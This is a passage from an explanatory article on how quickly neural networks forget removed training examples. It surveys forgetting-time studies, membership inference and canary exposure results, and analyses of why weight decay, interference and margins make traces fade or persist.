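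The researchers also tried raising the learning rate steadily for 100 epochs, aiming to make the network eventually forget every example in A. Under the other schedules, it forgot only a small fraction, so the rest had no forgetting times to compare. The same photograph could therefore be remembered for a whole run under one schedule and forgotten under another. Saying that a network remembers a mislabelled cat for five epochs means little without also giving the learning rate. The order in which examples are forgotten is likely to carry over to new settings better than the number of epochs.

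Which examples a network forgets also depends on what the later data contains. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, both halves of the data contained the same classes, whereas Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, divided CIFAR-100 by class. They trained ten networks on 50 classes for 100 epochs, then on the other 50 for another 100 epochs. The images that the networks had learned most slowly in the first phase were the first they got wrong in the second. The complex photographs in the mixture with MNIST were also slow to learn, but the networks remembered them.

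The two results are compatible if training on similar images helps a network retain the complex ones. In the mixture, the network kept training on B's photographs of horses and frogs. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the later data contained nothing from the old classes, and the network forgot the harder images first. Hacohen and Tuytelaars found the same order in test images. The networks had never trained on those images, so the order must at least partly reflect a loss of general ability, which is catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense.

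Hacohen and Tuytelaars also repeated the second phase with between 1,000 and 10,000 images of the old classes mixed in. The networks then continued to classify more of the test images from those classes correctly, even though none of these test images was in the mixture. With larger mixtures, the networks also kept classifying correctly images that they had learned more slowly.

### Losing the label and losing confidence

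All these measures record whether the network's top answer matches the label. Confidence can change a lot without changing the top answer, though a small shift is sometimes enough to change it. With ten classes, a label can be the top answer with a probability just above 0.1 if the other classes share the rest evenly, but another class can still rank higher even when the label's probability is just below 0.5.

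The invented photographs from the introduction show that forgetting times can put images in the wrong order if we read them as measures of how much trace is left. Suppose that after some epochs without the mislabelled cat, the network's confidence in "dog" has fallen from 0.90 to 0.45, while "cat" has risen to 0.50. The network now answers "cat", so the image may count as forgotten by second-split forgetting time. But the control model gives "dog" a probability of only 0.02, so the confidence gap is still 0.43, about half the original. Suppose too that confidence in the correct label for the rare breed has fallen from 0.95 to 0.35 and that no other class has more than 0.30. The network still answers correctly, so the image counts as remembered, although the confidence gap has shrunk from 0.65 to 0.05.

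The finding that networks forget mislabelled examples quickly shows only that they soon stop giving the wrong label. Their confidence in that label may not have returned to the control model's level.

An earlier measure takes account of the probabilities. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, trained a network on one dataset and then fine-tuned it on a separate holdout set until the loss stopped falling. For each original training example they compared the full list of class probabilities before and after. They call this holdout retraining. Their measure of the difference was the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

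$$D(p,q) = \sum_c (p_c - q_c)\,\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities of class $c$ before and after fine-tuning. With two classes, a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 gives a divergence of 0.89, although the network's answer stays the same. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 changes the answer but gives only 0.09.

Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned with a smaller learning rate than in the original training. A smaller rate would be a poor choice for measuring second-split forgetting time, because few answers would change, but the probabilities can still shift measurably. Carlini and colleagues also stress that fine-tuning must continue from the trained network. When they trained a second network from scratch instead, chance differences between the two runs made the rankings unstable.

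They wanted to find unusual examples, because they expected a network to treat a typical example the same whether or not it trained on it. The measure is less suited to following a memory over time, because it gives one comparison instead of a curve and counts a rise in confidence as much as an equal fall. It also includes changes unrelated to the label, such as probability moving from "horse" to "deer" on a photograph of a cat.

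A small change in an image's probabilities after fine-tuning does not show that the network has retained the image itself. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), the scores correlated strongly with adversarial distance, the smallest change to the pixels that changes a network's classification. Carlini and colleagues think that both measure how far an image lies from the boundary between two classes. A clear picture of an aeroplane may keep its probabilities through fine-tuning because it is far from any boundary, and a control model might give it the same probabilities.

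Kline (2025), in *Human-like Forgetting Curves in Deep Neural Networks*, did plot a curve, though for a whole class. Kline trained a small network on MNIST, then removed every 8 and continued for 80 epochs. The measure was a "recall probability", based on the activity in the network's last hidden layer, the layer just before its output. Before removing the 8s, Kline stored a typical pattern of activity, or prototype, for each digit. The recall probability compares the current activity $h$ with these prototypes:

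$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha \cdot \text{sim}(h, h_8)\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big(\alpha \cdot \text{sim}(h, h_c)\big)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures similarity, $h_c$ is the prototype for digit $c$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. For the 8s, this value fell quickly from 0.29 to about 0.20 and then slowly to about 0.18. Kline found that a power law fit the curve closely.

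The recall probability is based on similarity to fixed prototypes, which is different from the network's confidence that an 8 is an 8. A fully trained network would normally be very sure of most 8s, yet the recall probability started at only 0.29, which Kline attributes to features that 8 shares with digits such as 6 and 9. The recall probability can also fall without any forgetting, because training continues to alter the hidden layer while the prototypes stay fixed. The similarity may then drop even where the output layer has adjusted and the answer is unchanged. Removing all the 8s also changes the task, which makes the result closer to catastrophic forgetting than to the loss of individual examples.

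The power law also needs a stricter test, because Kline reports no other fit. The choice of curve matters because an exponential soon approaches zero, while a power law has a long tail. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, compared the two on networks that answered yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, such as whether an image contained a red object. They trained each network on a new question alone and tracked how its accuracy on earlier questions fell. They then fitted both curves to the first half of each record and used them to predict the second half. The power law fitted the first half far better, with a mean squared error of 0.0045 against 0.0198. On the second half the exponential had the lower error overall, at 0.0192 against 0.0232, but in only 24 of 45 individual cases. A close fit over 80 epochs is therefore weak evidence about what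 happens later. Kline also describes recall as settling near 0.18, which would also fit a curve that levels off above zero.

Davidson and Mozer found that a network's accuracy on a question fell more slowly after training on it stopped if the network had returned to that question in several rounds of training. Kline saw something similar after returning the 8s to training whenever recall fell to 80 per cent of its original value. Recall took about 4 epochs to fall that far the first time, about 10 the second and third times, and 31 the fourth. Both results concern whole tasks or classes, so they only suggest that a network might remember an individual image for longer after more training on it.

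Few studies from 2025 or 2026 plot confidence rather than correctness for individual removed examples. Daga and Ramu recorded confidence on every image after every epoch, but they measured forgetting only by whether the answers were right or wrong, and they never removed any images from the training set.

Some methods for speeding up training produce records that could show how long a network stays confident about an image without training on it. *KAKURENBO* (Nguyen, Gerofi and colleagues, 2023) temporarily hides images that have a low loss and that the network classifies correctly with a confidence of at least 0.7. After each epoch, it runs the network on the hidden images again to decide which should return. One version of *Progressive Data Dropout* (Shriram, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule, leaving out images above a confidence threshold and checking all images again after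 every epoch. But in both methods an image returns to training once the network's confidence on it falls too far, so the record of its decline ends early. The rules also select images on which a control model may well be just as confident.

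## How fast the detectable trace fades in image and speech models

Jagielski and colleagues avoid both problems. They train a model on some extra examples for a time, permanently remove them from training, and compare the model with one that never trained on them. They repeatedly use a membership inference test to check whether the two models can be told apart.

Privacy researchers call a test for traces of a training example an attack. A training algorithm $(\mathcal{A}, \alpha, k)$-forgets an example if, $k$ steps after it last uses the example, the attack $\mathcal{A}$ has a success rate of at most $\alpha$. When the attack only has to decide whether the network was trained on the example, guessing is right half the time. Setting $\alpha$ to 50 per cent therefore means that the network has forgotten the example when the attack does no better than guessing.

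This definition makes forgetting relative to a particular attack, so a stronger attack might still detect a trace. Jagielski and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot prove an example is gone, though they see no reason why better attacks would reverse the trends. The definition also treats an example that never left a trace as forgotten immediately, at $k = 0$. The researchers therefore mostly used examples that a network can get right only by memorising them, so that there would be a trace to measure.

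They inserted these examples in two ways. In the design they call POISON, the extra examples are in the training set from the start, and the researchers remove them after a set number of steps. This suits small datasets that the network goes through many times, and it resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning. In INJECT, the network trains on ordinary data up to a chosen step, then on the extra examples once or several times in a row, and then on the ordinary data again. This works better for large datasets, where an epoch lasts thousands of steps and shuffling could put an example's last use anywhere in it. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the two designs gave similar curves when the network used each example ten times in total.

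### Ten epochs on ImageNet

For the main image experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for 90 epochs of about 5,000 steps each. At epoch 50, they trained a saved copy of the network ten times on a single batch of extra images. A second run continued from the same saved copy without the extra images.

Jagielski and colleagues calibrated the attack to account for images that are easy to classify. They took each image's score in the later network and subtracted its score in the copy saved just before the insertion, so a high later score counts for little if the saved copy already classified the image with high confidence. Few real attackers would have that copy, so this attack is stronger than most that a finished model would face.

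They report the attack's precision, which is the share of its "trained on it" answers that are correct, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 10 per cent of the images the network had not trained on. Precision stayed very high for many epochs and fell to roughly 65 per cent only after about ten epochs, or 50,000 steps. If trained and untrained images are equally common, the attack still detected about 19 per cent of the trained ones at that point, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so the trace was weak but had not disappeared. The measurements end there, so it is unclear whether precision would have kept falling to 50 per cent or levelled off above it.

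### Canaries in a speech model

Jagielski and colleagues trained a speech recogniser for 100,000 steps on LibriSpeech, a set of recorded readings with transcripts. The extra examples were canaries, artificial examples that researchers insert to measure how well a model retains them. Each canary was a string of seven or ten randomly chosen words, read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The researchers made 320 canaries and put each into the training data 1, 4, 10 or 20 times.

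They measured retention by exposure, which comes from *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of memorisation in language models. It compares the canary with many others of the same kind that the researchers could have inserted but did not:

$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |\mathcal{S}| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all candidates, and the rank of the canary $s$ is its position when the candidates are sorted by the model's loss, lowest first. A canary halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, and each further bit of exposure halves the share of candidates an attacker would have to try before reaching it. Some word strings are easier to transcribe than others, so Jagielski and colleagues first subtracted from each candidate's loss its average loss in 11 reference models trained without the canaries.

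They removed the canaries after 50,000 steps. For those repeated 20 times, exposure then fell as follows:

| Steps since removal | Exposure | Equivalent position among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | Top 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | Top 1 in 49 |
| 50,000 | About 2 | Top 1 in 4 |

The drop of 8.4 bits in the first 10,000 steps made the canaries $2^{8.4}$, or about 340, times harder to guess. (Jagielski and colleagues give 330.) The next 40,000 steps removed only about 3.6 more bits, an average rate roughly nine times slower. At the end of training, exposure was slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on. The same group's small language model also forgot its canaries, within 10,000 steps.

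Exposure depends only on a canary's rank among the candidates, which can hide part of the decline. A canary ranked first has the highest possible exposure however large its lead, so the model can lose much of its extra confidence in the canary before exposure starts to fall.

Exposure can also be low because of the choice of canary. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, put canaries made by the 2022 method into the fine-tuning data of larger speech models, with 300 and 600 million weights, and measured exposure without reference models. Exposure was low because the models could transcribe such recordings well without having trained on them. They then sped the recordings up fourfold. Models that had not trained on any sped-up speech got nearly every character wrong, and the larger model's exposure almost always reached the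 maximum for canaries it had trained on 16 times. Wang and colleagues did not remove any canaries during training, so they did not measure the rate of forgetting. Their results suggest that a similar decay experiment on a large modern recogniser would need either reference models or more unusual canaries.

### What slows the fading

Repetition made the trace last much longer. On ImageNet, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70 per cent for images the network had trained on ten times in a row. For images it had trained on once, precision was already below 70 per cent after 200 steps, a twenty-fifth of an epoch. The pattern was the same for speech canaries.

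The hardest images also stayed detectable for much longer than the rest. Jagielski and colleagues ranked ImageNet test images by their loss in a fully trained model, then inserted images from different parts of the ranking into training. The trace of easy and moderately hard images faded very quickly.

"Longer" here means more time until the attack falls to a given success rate, and that time depends partly on the initial success rate. Suppose every image's trace halved each epoch and the attack failed once a trace fell below 0.5 on some scale. A trace that began at 4 would last three epochs and one that began at 1 would last one, though both faded at the same proportional rate. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that the starting level matters, especially for exposure. Their results show that repeated and hard examples remain at risk for longer, but they don't show that the network loses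 a smaller fraction of its memory of them at each step.

ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers forgot moderately hard images at about the same speed, and only the largest remembered the hardest ones noticeably longer. Jagielski and colleagues think that even the smallest may have been big enough to memorise freely. Changing the momentum, a setting that carries part of each update into later ones, made no clear difference. Images inserted at epoch 20 became undetectable sooner than those inserted later, but timing made little difference between epochs 40 and 80. Speech canaries stayed detectable longer if the researchers removed them later, but the model had also trained more on those canaries.

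The learning rate affected how fast the trace faded only when it changed during the run. Using a higher or lower rate throughout made little difference, presumably because that scales the update from the inserted images and all later updates by the same factor. The ImageNet recipe cut the rate tenfold at epoch 60, and the attack still had high precision on images inserted at epoch 59, even 14,000 steps after their insertion. The network had learned those images through updates ten times as large as the later ones, which could do less to overwrite them. The trace of images inserted just after the cut faded unusually fast, and fading returned to its normal speed about two epochs later. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the network's weights are less stable immediately after a cut.

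Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, have since found a strong effect of the learning rate in much larger models. They fine-tuned four models that handle both images and text to find buttons and input fields in screenshots, with random codes as the canaries. When the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, codes that a model last trained on near the end of the run had the highest exposure. When the rate declined smoothly towards zero, the order reversed, and codes last used about halfway through had higher exposure than those last used near the end. A text model fine-tuned on customers' banking questions gave the same reversal. It trained on each canary eight times, all within one fifth of the run:

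| Placement in training | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, declining rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

These measurements of the finished model combine how strong a trace was at first with how much of it has faded. The late canaries in the right-hand column had hardly any time to be forgotten, so they probably scored low because the learning rate was by then too small for them to leave much of a trace. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) gives the same explanation for a similar drop at the end of training.

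To separate the two effects, researchers have to test the model at intervals from the moment of insertion, as Jagielski and colleagues did. Banaei and colleagues did the same with documents they added to a language model's training while its learning rate fell steadily to zero. The earliest documents raised the model's log probability by 0.084 nats per token at their peak, and 21 per cent of that gain remained at the end of training. The latest documents raised it by only 0.022, but 82 per cent remained. Both groups finished at about 0.018, so anyone testing only the finished model would have seen no sign of fading.

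### Hard images and wrong labels

The slow fading of hard images is compatible with the finding by Maini and colleagues that networks soon stop predicting wrong labels, even though a mislabelled image is about as hard as an image can be. A network that has stopped predicting a label can still have a large confidence gap, which a membership inference test can detect.

To see how far the two tests can disagree, take the typical cat and the mislabelled cat from the introduction, with the same confidences as before in the control model and at the moment of removal. Suppose that training then continues for some time without them:

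| | Typical cat | Cat with the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Control model's confidence | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Confidence at removal | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Confidence later | 0.972 | 0.20 |
| Label still the top answer later? | Yes | No |
| Chance of detection at removal | 19% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of detection later | 11% | 89% |

The detection rates are for an attack with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The attack uses the log-odds of the confidence, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the calculation assumes that these have a standard deviation of 1 between training runs. The mislabelled cat's log-odds have fallen to −1.39, but the control model's are −3.89, so the network is still 2.5 standard deviations above the control. For the typical cat, the difference is only 0.07. Measured by second-split forgetting time, the network has forgotten the mislabelled cat and remembers the typical one, yet the attack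 easily detects the mislabelled cat and barely does better than guessing on the typical one.

Jagielski and colleagues saw this kind of disagreement when they tracked the network's accuracy on the hard images they had inserted ten times. Accuracy stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, as if the network had lost whatever it had gained from the images, but the attack's precision was still about 70 per cent. The loss on these images took longer to level off and matched the attack better.

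This explains how both findings can hold, but it does not show that mislabelled images stay detectable as long as other hard ones. The hard images in the ImageNet experiment were those with a high loss, which could be rare, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Neither group ran a membership inference test on images it had deliberately mislabelled. Because the cat images still in the training set contradict the label "dog", the confidence gap on the mislabelled cat might shrink faster than the gap on a rare breed, even if it starts out larger.

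### Continued training on small datasets

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) had earlier been more pessimistic about forgetting. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, they concluded that removing the data and training the same network further on the rest takes far too long to be a practical way to satisfy a deletion request. They tested this with ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

Graves and colleagues found that after ten more epochs on CIFAR-100, the network still classified about 40 per cent of the removed data correctly. On MNIST, they removed the digit 3 and attempted model inversion, an attack that gradually adjusts an image until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. Ten epochs later, the attack could still produce something recognisable as a 3. They had to judge this by eye because they knew of no good numerical measure of recognisability.

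Their membership inference results suggest the opposite. Before removal, the attack correctly identified 97 per cent of a set of individual CIFAR-100 images as training data. This fell to 9 per cent after one epoch without the images, 6 per cent after two, and zero after three. By Jagielski and colleagues' definition, that would be fast forgetting.

Neither result establishes how long the traces of individual images lasted. The attack did not adjust for the difficulty of each image, and a score of zero means that it classed every removed image as one the network had not trained on. This can happen when the network's confidence falls below the level the attack uses to identify training data, even if it remains well above a control model's. The 40 per cent accuracy also needs to be compared with a control model's. If a whole class was removed, nearly all the remaining accuracy comes from the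 earlier training, because a network that had never trained on that class would almost never predict it. If the removed images were scattered across classes that are still in the data, a control model might do just as well.

The recovered 3s are stronger evidence, but of what the network retained about a class, not about any one handwritten digit.

Jagielski and colleagues also note that Graves and colleagues tested only small datasets. An epoch of a small dataset has few steps, so counting in epochs exaggerates how much training these networks had after the removal. At the batch size of 256 used for ImageNet, ten epochs of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, would take about 2,000 steps, compared with 50,000 steps for ten epochs of ImageNet.

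### Pretraining data after fine-tuning

Later experiments have looked for traces of pretraining data in models after fine-tuning for another purpose. In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) pretrained 129 image classifiers, each on a random half of the Tiny ImageNet dataset, and fine-tuned them on Caltech 101, which has different classes. The fine-tuned networks could no longer output the original labels, so the researchers looked at the probabilities of all the new classes. Including one photograph of a dugong in pretraining, for example, raised the probability the fine-tuned networks gave to that photograph showing an elephant or a platypus.

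With false alarms held to 1 per cent, a standard attack on the networks before fine-tuning detected 60.1 per cent of their training images. After fine-tuning, the new attack detected this share:

| Weights changed in fine-tuning | Pretraining images detected |
|---|---|
| New final layer only | 41.5% |
| Last two layers (34% of weights) | 26.5% |
| Last three layers (96% of weights) | 20.6% |

The first drop, from 60.1 to 41.5 per cent, came from changing the output layer and the attack. The other pretrained layers stayed the same, so this drop is not forgetting in the usual sense. The further drop to 20.6 per cent better indicates how much of the trace the new training overwrote. In a separate test, Abascal and colleagues took networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned every layer for 20 epochs to recognise cat and dog breeds. The attack's AUC was then 0.55, barely better than guessing.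 But CIFAR-100 images were much harder to detect even before fine-tuning, so forgetting alone does not explain the weak result.

Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) tried to recover people's names from a speech model in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*. They pretrained the model for a million steps on recordings without transcripts, then fine-tuned it to transcribe speech for 10,000 steps on data that excluded recordings containing names with a title such as "mister". When they played it recordings from the pretraining data with noise covering the name, it filled in the correct name in about 1.5 per cent of them and some name in 11 to 14 per cent.

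As a control, they also pretrained a model on data with such names filtered out. It supplied the correct name in at most 0.3 per cent of the recordings, but still supplied some name in 10 to 12 per cent. Most of the names the first model produced were therefore guesses it would have made anyway. Its correct names came almost entirely from recordings it had last trained on at least 10,000 steps earlier.

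## Why a memory persists or fades

The pretrained speech model could still fill in some names correctly after 10,000 steps of training on other recordings. Later training can weaken that memory only by changing the weights that store it. In the simplest case, later training changes no weights, so the memory remains.

### When later training changes nothing

Take a linear model with two weights. To make a prediction, it multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the results, written $w \cdot x$. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The model trains on two examples:

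- $x_r = (1, 0)$ with label 1, which we will remove
- $x_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with label −1, which stays

Only the weights $w = (1, -2)$ fit both examples exactly, since they give 1 for the first and $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$ for the second. Now remove $x_r$ and continue training. The gradient from the retained example is

$$(w \cdot x_1 - y_1)\,x_1$$

where $y_1$ is its label. The bracket is already zero, so the weights never move again, and the prediction for $x_r$ stays at 1 however long training continues. A control model that starts with both weights at zero and trains only on $x_1$ ends at $(-0.6, -0.8)$ and predicts −0.6 for $x_r$. The difference of 1.6 is permanent. (These are differences between predicted numbers, but they play the same part as the confidence gap.)

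The argument in the introduction was that a model with a convex loss keeps no trace of a removed example if it trains all the way to the minimum. That argument works only if the minimum is a single point. The loss here is also convex, but with one example and two weights it has a line of minima, and the two models stop at different points on it.

The same holds for any linear model with more weights than remaining examples. Each gradient is a multiple of a remaining example's input, so training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to all those inputs. Deep networks have no such fixed directions, because their gradients change as the weights change. But a deep network also stops changing when its remaining data produces no gradient, unless something other than the data moves its weights.

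### Weight decay

Weight decay does move them. To follow its effect, split the trained weights into two parts:

$$(1, -2) = (-0.6, -0.8) + (1.6, -1.2)$$

The first part equals the control model's weights. The second part is the trace. It is at right angles to $x_1$, so it doesn't change the prediction for the retained example, but it adds 1.6 to the prediction for $x_r$.

Weight decay multiplies both parts by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Whenever the first part shrinks, the model's error on $x_1$ grows and the gradient restores almost all of the loss. Nothing restores the second part. After $t$ steps, the prediction for the removed example is therefore about

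$$-0.6 + 1.6\,e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0005$, the model's output on the removed example changes sign after about 19,600 steps, or some 50 epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128. The model then gives the opposite answer, although more than a third of the example's trace remains.

The learning rate in the exponent affects how fast the trace fades as much as the decay strength does. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the trace fade ten times more slowly, and a schedule that ends near zero almost stops the fading. In a large training run, how much of the trace survives therefore depends more on the total decay remaining than on the number of steps.

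Momentum speeds up the fading. In the usual implementation, a momentum of 0.9 eventually multiplies the effect of each update by ten, including the part due to weight decay. The same calculation then gives about 2,000 steps, or five epochs. Maini and colleagues used this momentum and decay strength in their second-split experiments, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.1 in the tenth epoch. If the rate rose steadily from near zero and each batch held 128 images, weight decay would have removed only about 12 per cent of a trace in the first five epochs, so it is unlikely to be the main reason networks drop wrong labels so early.

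These formulas are exact only for linear models. Many deep networks rescale the output of each layer, so shrinking all of a layer's weights equally does not change the network's output. Weight decay can still erase a trace in these networks if training on the remaining data rebuilds only some parts of the weights.

### Interference from other examples

Training on other examples can also overwrite a trace directly. In a linear model, one step on an example $x_j$ with label $y_j$ changes the prediction for the removed example by

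$$-\eta\,(w \cdot x_j - y_j)\,(x_j \cdot x_r)$$

The first bracket is the model's current error on $x_j$, and the second is the similarity between the two inputs. Suppose we remove $x_r$ and then add a new example, $(0.8, 0.6)$ with label −1. The model predicts −0.4 for it, an error of 0.6, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the prediction for $x_r$ by 0.048. If the new example were $(0, 1)$ instead, the step would not change that prediction, however large the error. It could still affect the prediction indirectly by worsening the fit to $x_1$, because later steps that correct that fit could also change the prediction for $x_r$.

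In a deep network, the relevant similarity is between the gradients of the two examples, and the formula is only an approximation for small steps. The same reasoning still distinguishes the mislabelled cat from the rare-breed cat. Updates on the many correctly labelled cats all lower the probability of "dog" for the mislabelled one, whereas few examples resemble the rare-breed cat closely enough to change its prediction much.

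Measurements of gradients give this some support. In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) trained a small network on MNIST after giving 20,000 of the digits random labels. The gradients of easy examples pointed in much more similar directions than those of difficult ones. In a second experiment, training a network on only the easy images of CIFAR-10 barely improved its accuracy on the difficult ones, while training on only the difficult images substantially improved accuracy on both.

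To find the difficult images, Liu and colleagues used a kind of control within each network. For each example, they set aside a part of the network that never trained on it. The difference in loss between that part and the part that did train on the example approximates the memorisation score. They never removed examples partway through training, so their results explain why a trace of a difficult example might avoid interference but don't measure how long it does so.

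In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) measured the conflict between the gradients of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 10 per cent of the images. The mislabelled images produced a combined gradient as large as that of the correctly labelled images, and the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period in which the network learned the wrong labels.

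While the mislabelled images are in training, the pull toward fitting them and the pull against it roughly balance. Removing the images leaves only the pull against fitting them. Some opposition would appear however the data were split in two, because the total gradient approaches zero near a minimum, so the two groups' gradients must nearly cancel. The large gradient from so few images is more informative than the opposition itself.

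### Large margins and small updates

Cross-entropy loss always leaves a small gradient because the probability of the labelled class never quite reaches 1, whereas the gradient of squared loss is zero once the model fits an example exactly. For a classifier with two classes, let an example's margin be the log-odds the network gives to the labelled class. A margin of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.953, and a margin of 7 to 0.9991. The gradient is proportional to 1 minus this probability, which for a large margin $z$ is about $e^{-z}$. Each step therefore adds less than the one before, and the margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the simplest case, with one example of length 1 and a learning rate of 1, the margin is about 7 after a thousand steps and about 14 after a million.

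If the network trained on an example for a long time before it was removed, the example's margin must fall a long way before the network's answer changes. Remaining examples that the network has also learned well have tiny gradients, so they reduce that margin very slowly.

The two-example model shows how strong the combined effect can be. Treat the labels as classes, and suppose that both examples have the same margin when we remove $x_r$. Every gain of 1 in the margin of $x_1$ now costs $x_r$ 0.6. Without weight decay and with a learning rate of 0.1, these are the waits until the model changes its answer for $x_r$:

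| Margin at removal | Confidence at removal | Steps until the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | About 30,000 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | About 1.3 billion |

A difference in confidence of less than 0.05 separates a short wait from a practically endless one. Adding weight decay of 0.0005 reduces the longer wait to about 23,000 steps.

Ordinary training rarely includes such a quiet period. A network keeps receiving large updates if it moves on to new data or still makes many mistakes on the old data. In the second-split experiments, the network had never trained on any of the images in half B, and some of them were mislabelled. Its larger errors on these images could change its old answers much sooner.

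### What Maini and colleagues proved

Maini and colleagues analysed second-split forgetting mathematically, combining interference and growing margins. They studied a linear model with two classes and far more input dimensions than examples. The data follows the design of their artificial dataset, in which each group has its own informative positions amid random noise. Half A contains one mislabelled example from a common group and one correctly labelled example from a rare group. Half B contains no mislabelled or rare examples.

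The model trains on A for $T$ steps and then on B for $t$ steps. Its weights after the first phase are

$$w_A(T) = \hat{w}_A \log T + \rho_A(T)$$

Here $\hat{w}_A$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example in A a margin of at least 1, and $\rho_A$ is a remainder that stays bounded. The mislabelled and the rare example are both so hard to fit that $\hat{w}_A$ gives each a margin of exactly 1, the least allowed. They therefore start the second phase with margins of about $\log T$. During that phase the margins become

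$$\text{mislabelled: } \log T + c_m + \xi_m - k\mu^2 B_1(t)$$

$$\text{rare: } \log T + c_r + \xi_r$$

The constants $c_m$ and $c_r$ come from the remainder. The terms $\xi_m$ and $\xi_r$ are random with mean zero, and arise from chance overlap between each example's noise and the examples in B. Only the mislabelled example has a further term, in which $B_1(t)$ is the total influence so far of the examples in B that belong to its group, and $k\mu^2$ measures how much members of that group have in common. This term keeps growing and pushes the margin towards the opposite, correct label. The rare example has no group members in B, so its margin only drifts at random.

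It follows from this difference, by their theorem, that with high probability there is a time when the model no longer gives the mislabelled example its wrong label but still classifies the rare one correctly. If the informative positions make up a fixed share of the input, the probability that no such time exists falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

The other theorem describes what happens if training on B never ends. The weights keep growing with $\log t$, so the contribution of B eventually far exceeds the fixed starting value of $\log T$. In the limit, the model's answers depend only on the data in B. The model gives the mislabelled example its true label and classifies complex examples correctly, because B contains others like them. It classifies the rare example correctly about half the time, which is no better than chance.

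The trace remains after this kind of forgetting. The $\log T$ in both margins never shrinks as $t$ grows, just as the trace in the two-example model never shrank without weight decay. The answer changes because the other terms become large enough to determine it. The log-odds can therefore still differ from a control model's after the answer has changed, although the difference becomes too small to see in the probabilities once both models are almost certain.

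Both theorems apply only to linear models. Their proofs assume exponential loss (close to cross-entropy for well-fitted examples), a small learning rate, no weight decay, and groups that share no informative positions. Real rare images share features with common ones, which may be why rarity and forgetting time were barely related in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

### A single point with a permanent effect

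Jagielski and colleagues constructed a case in which one example permanently changes a model, even though later data also changes it. They used k-means, which sorts points into $k$ clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and then moving each centre to the average of its points.

The data lies on a line, in three clusters around −1, 0.03 and 1, but the method is allowed only two centres. It first trains on ten points from each outer cluster. In half of the comparison, this first dataset also includes a single point from the middle cluster, at −0.01. The method then continues training on 100 new points from each of the three clusters.

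Without the extra point, the centres start near −1 and 1, and the middle cluster joins the right-hand centre because that centre is slightly closer (0.97 away, against 1.03). When the extra point is present, it is slightly closer to the left-hand centre and pulls that centre to about −0.91. Most of the middle cluster is then closer to the left-hand centre (0.94 against 0.97) and joins it instead. Once the cluster has joined one side, it holds the centre there, and more data of the same kind does not reverse the assignment. Over 200 trials, a test based on the final clusters correctly identified whether the extra point had been present 97 per cent of the time.

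A removed point can have a lasting effect here because the method is non-convex. It has two stable solutions, and the extra point decides between them. Deep networks are also non-convex, so they could in principle show a similar effect. But the researchers placed the middle cluster almost exactly halfway between the others so that one point could decide the outcome. They found that traces faded in their neural networks, and they suggest that current attacks may be unable to exploit the path that training took.

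### Randomness in later training

A trace can also be too small to matter for any prediction and still be detectable by someone who knows exactly how training went. Jagielski and colleagues proved this for a model that estimates an average by gradient descent. Its estimate $\theta$ moves towards each example $x$ in turn:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 2\eta(\theta - x)$$

Suppose two training runs use the same examples in the same order, except for one example. Each later step multiplies the difference between the runs by $1 - 2\eta$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, about two ten-billionths of the difference remains after 100 steps. It never becomes exactly zero, so an attacker who knows all the other examples and their order can repeat both runs and see which one matches the trained model.

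The researchers also tested the attack on a logistic regression classifier of clothing images, trained with batches in a fixed order. For examples used in the fifth epoch, the attack was still right 97 per cent of the time after 95 more epochs. They attribute the errors to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors calculate. For an attacker without the exact data and order, the trace became steadily harder to detect.

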